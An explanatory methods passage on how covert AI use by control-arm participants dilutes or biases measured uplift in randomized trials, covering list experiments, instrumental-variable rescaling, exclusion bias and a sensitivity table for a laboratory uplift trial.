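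Another option is the list experiment, which Sehgal and colleagues used in their survey of Prolific workers. One group saw three harmless statements, such as having recently done a study with audio or video, and reported how many were true. A second group did the same with those three plus a fourth about using AI to help with a study. If the averages are 1.20 and 1.34, about 14% of people have used AI to help with a study. This works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people answer the others and if they report the total honestly, as *Hidden Topics* (2026) explains.

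Privacy makes both methods less precise. In Sehgal and colleagues' study, list responses from 1,996 people gave an interval of 9.7% to 18.7%, while direct answers from 504 people gave a narrower one of 8.7% to 14.3%. Everyone in the list group saw two lists, only one of which included the AI statement, which gets more information from each respondent. The added privacy did not clearly increase admissions, and both estimates were far below the rate in the workers' chat histories. People may have forgotten brief uses of ChatGPT or not regarded them as help, and privacy can't correct for either.

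If 10% of people used AI, the birthday method would need about four and a half times as many respondents as a direct question to be equally precise. In a control arm of 76 people, its margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. For a trial of that size, researchers are better off asking directly, promising no penalty, and correcting the result for people who lie.

### How hidden use shrinks a measured effect

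Suppose that AI improves everyone's result by the same amount. The average in each arm is then the unaided average plus that amount multiplied by the share of the arm who used AI. Subtracting one arm from the other cancels the unaided average:

measured effect = (AI use in the treatment arm − AI use in the control arm) × true effect

If everyone in the treatment arm uses AI and 25% of controls do too, a true effect of 20 percentage points is measured as 15. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the measured effect, so the trial needs (20/15)², or about 1.8, times as many participants. If only 90% of the treatment arm uses AI and 25% of controls still do, the measured effect falls to 13 points and the trial needs almost 2.4 times as many.

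Adding participants restores the trial's chance of detecting an effect, but its estimate will still approach 15 points instead of 20. *Heterogeneity in pragmatic randomised trials* makes the same point about medical trials in which patients in one group can easily get the other group's treatment.

Hidden AI use can shrink or inflate a measured effect. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which AI use by 10% of participants reduced an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which 4.4% use inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points. Inflation can occur in an experiment on opinions, where a chatbot's answers may shift more in response to the treatment than a person's would. The formula suits uplift studies better because the treatment in those studies is AI itself.

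### Scaling the effect back up

Researchers can reverse the dilution by dividing the measured effect by the difference in AI use, so 15 points divided by 0.75 gives 20 again. Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate. The random assignment is the "instrument", since it changes who uses AI but has no connection with how able they are. *What are the statistical implications of treatment non‐compliance in cluster randomized trials* lists the main assumptions, which in an uplift study would be:

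- Chance alone decided who was in which arm.
- People assigned to AI really did use it more.
- Assignment affected results only by changing whether people used AI.
- Nobody did the opposite of what they were told in both cases, using AI only if forbidden to.

The corrected figure describes people who use AI when they are given it and do without it when it is forbidden. It excludes people who would use AI whatever the rules, because they never work without it during the trial. If AI helps them more or less than it helps others, the average effect for everyone will differ from the corrected figure. *Mendelian randomization with a binary exposure variable* notes that, without further assumptions, researchers can only calculate a range for that average.

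The third assumption is the weakest in an uplift study. Participants in the treatment arm may spend hours a day with the best models, while a control participant asks a free chatbot one question on a phone. Suppose open use raises success by 20 points and covert use by only 10. If 25% of controls use AI covertly, the measured effect is 17.5 points. Dividing by 0.75 to correct for covert use gives 23.3, which is too high. As long as covert use helps, but no more than open use, the true effect lies between the uncorrected and corrected figures.

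Rescaling also stretches the margin of error by the same factor, so a result that could be due to chance before the correction still could be afterward. It is therefore sensible to make the corrected analysis secondary. In *The 4MOTHERS trial of the impact of a mobile money-based intervention*, a study of maternity care in Madagascar, the main analysis compares the groups as assigned, and a secondary one corrects for women who did not use the service as assigned.

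The same algebra can repair a human baseline. If c is the share who secretly used AI and a is the average score with AI, then

unaided score = (recorded score − c × a) / (1 − c)

In the earlier example, the recorded baseline was 69%, AI users scored 90%, and 30% of participants used AI. The formula returns the true unaided score of 60%. If the researchers believed only 20% had used AI, they would get about 64%. They can measure *a* by letting a separate group use AI openly, but the result is right only if the covert users are about as able as everyone else.

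### Why dropping people breaks the comparison

Removing everyone who broke the rules can bias the comparison, because random assignment makes the two arms comparable only as whole groups, and people who break rules differ from those who keep them. In the Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial, people who took their placebo regularly survived longer than people who didn't. The placebo contained no drug, so the two groups must have differed in other ways.

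Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, argue that statistical adjustment can deal with such differences by giving more weight to people who kept to the rules but otherwise resemble those who didn't. This requires good data on whatever influences both rule-breaking and results, which an uplift study of novices rarely has.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, excluding the 25 people who fell short of the attendance requirement raised the measured uplift for growing cells from 13.6 to 17.2 percentage points and lowered the p-value from 0.059 to 0.025. Only four of those 25 people had succeeded. The exclusion removed almost equal numbers from each arm, but their reasons for leaving may have differed between arms.

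### A table for the control arm with four admitted users

Four of the 76 controls in that trial (5.3%) admitted using AI. If they benefited as much as the AI group did, the measured uplift of 13.6 points for growing cells should be corrected to 13.6 / 0.947, or 14.4 points. They probably benefited less, since none reported using AI in more than a quarter of sessions.

The real number of users could be higher. Among Prolific workers, surveys seem to have found at most a third of those who had ever used AI for a study. If the same were true here, four admissions would mean at least 12 users. Xu and Malkin's results, from under 10% on one platform to over 80% on another, are a reason not to settle on a single figure. The best response is a sensitivity table, which repeats the calculation for a range of hidden rates:

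| Controls who used AI | Rescaled uplift in points (95% interval) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 (−1.7 to 28.8) | 13.6 |
| 4 (5%), those who admitted it | 14.3 (−1.8 to 30.4) | 18.8 |
| 11 (14%), adding those who gave no answer | 15.9 (−1.9 to 33.7) | 28.0 |
| 19 (25%) | 18.1 (−2.2 to 38.4) | 38.6 |
| 38 (50%) | 27.1 (−3.3 to 57.6) | 63.6 |

The intervals use a simple approximation and treat the number of users as known. They all include zero because the sample is small, whatever rate of hidden use is assumed. The estimate changes little until about a quarter of the controls are users. If more than 80% were users, the formula would give a negative success rate for controls working without AI, so the data rule out such high rates if covert use helped as much as open use.

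The middle column is also calculated as if everyone in the AI arm used AI, although some of them hardly did. If 5% of that arm did not use it, the uplift in the second row would be 15.1 points instead of 14.3.

The last column shows the uplift if every hidden user succeeded and would have failed without AI. It does not assume that AI helps everyone equally. With four hidden users, the control arm's 42 successes would fall to 38, or 50%, and the uplift would be 18.8 points. If AI never makes anyone fail, the true uplift for these participants is between 13.6 and 18.8 points. If AI can make people fail, the lower limit is 8.3, because four controls whom AI misled might have succeeded alone. Hidden use by a given percentage of the control arm can change the uplift by at most that many points in either direction.

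These bounds are wide, but they don't depend on who the hidden users were or how much AI helped them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) requires sensitivity analyses in such trials. Researchers should choose which rates of hidden use to assume before they see the results, so that they can't pick the row with the result they prefer.

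Hidden AI use can distort results for rare outcomes much more. Only five controls and four people with AI completed the trial's core sequence of tasks. If three of those five controls had depended on AI, the unaided success rate would be two in 76, and AI would have about doubled it. If the five included all four controls who admitted using AI, and none of the four could have succeeded alone, AI would have nearly quadrupled the unaided rate. A company that adds safeguards when a model doubles novices' success could not rely on this outcome to decide whether to add them, even before allowing for chance.
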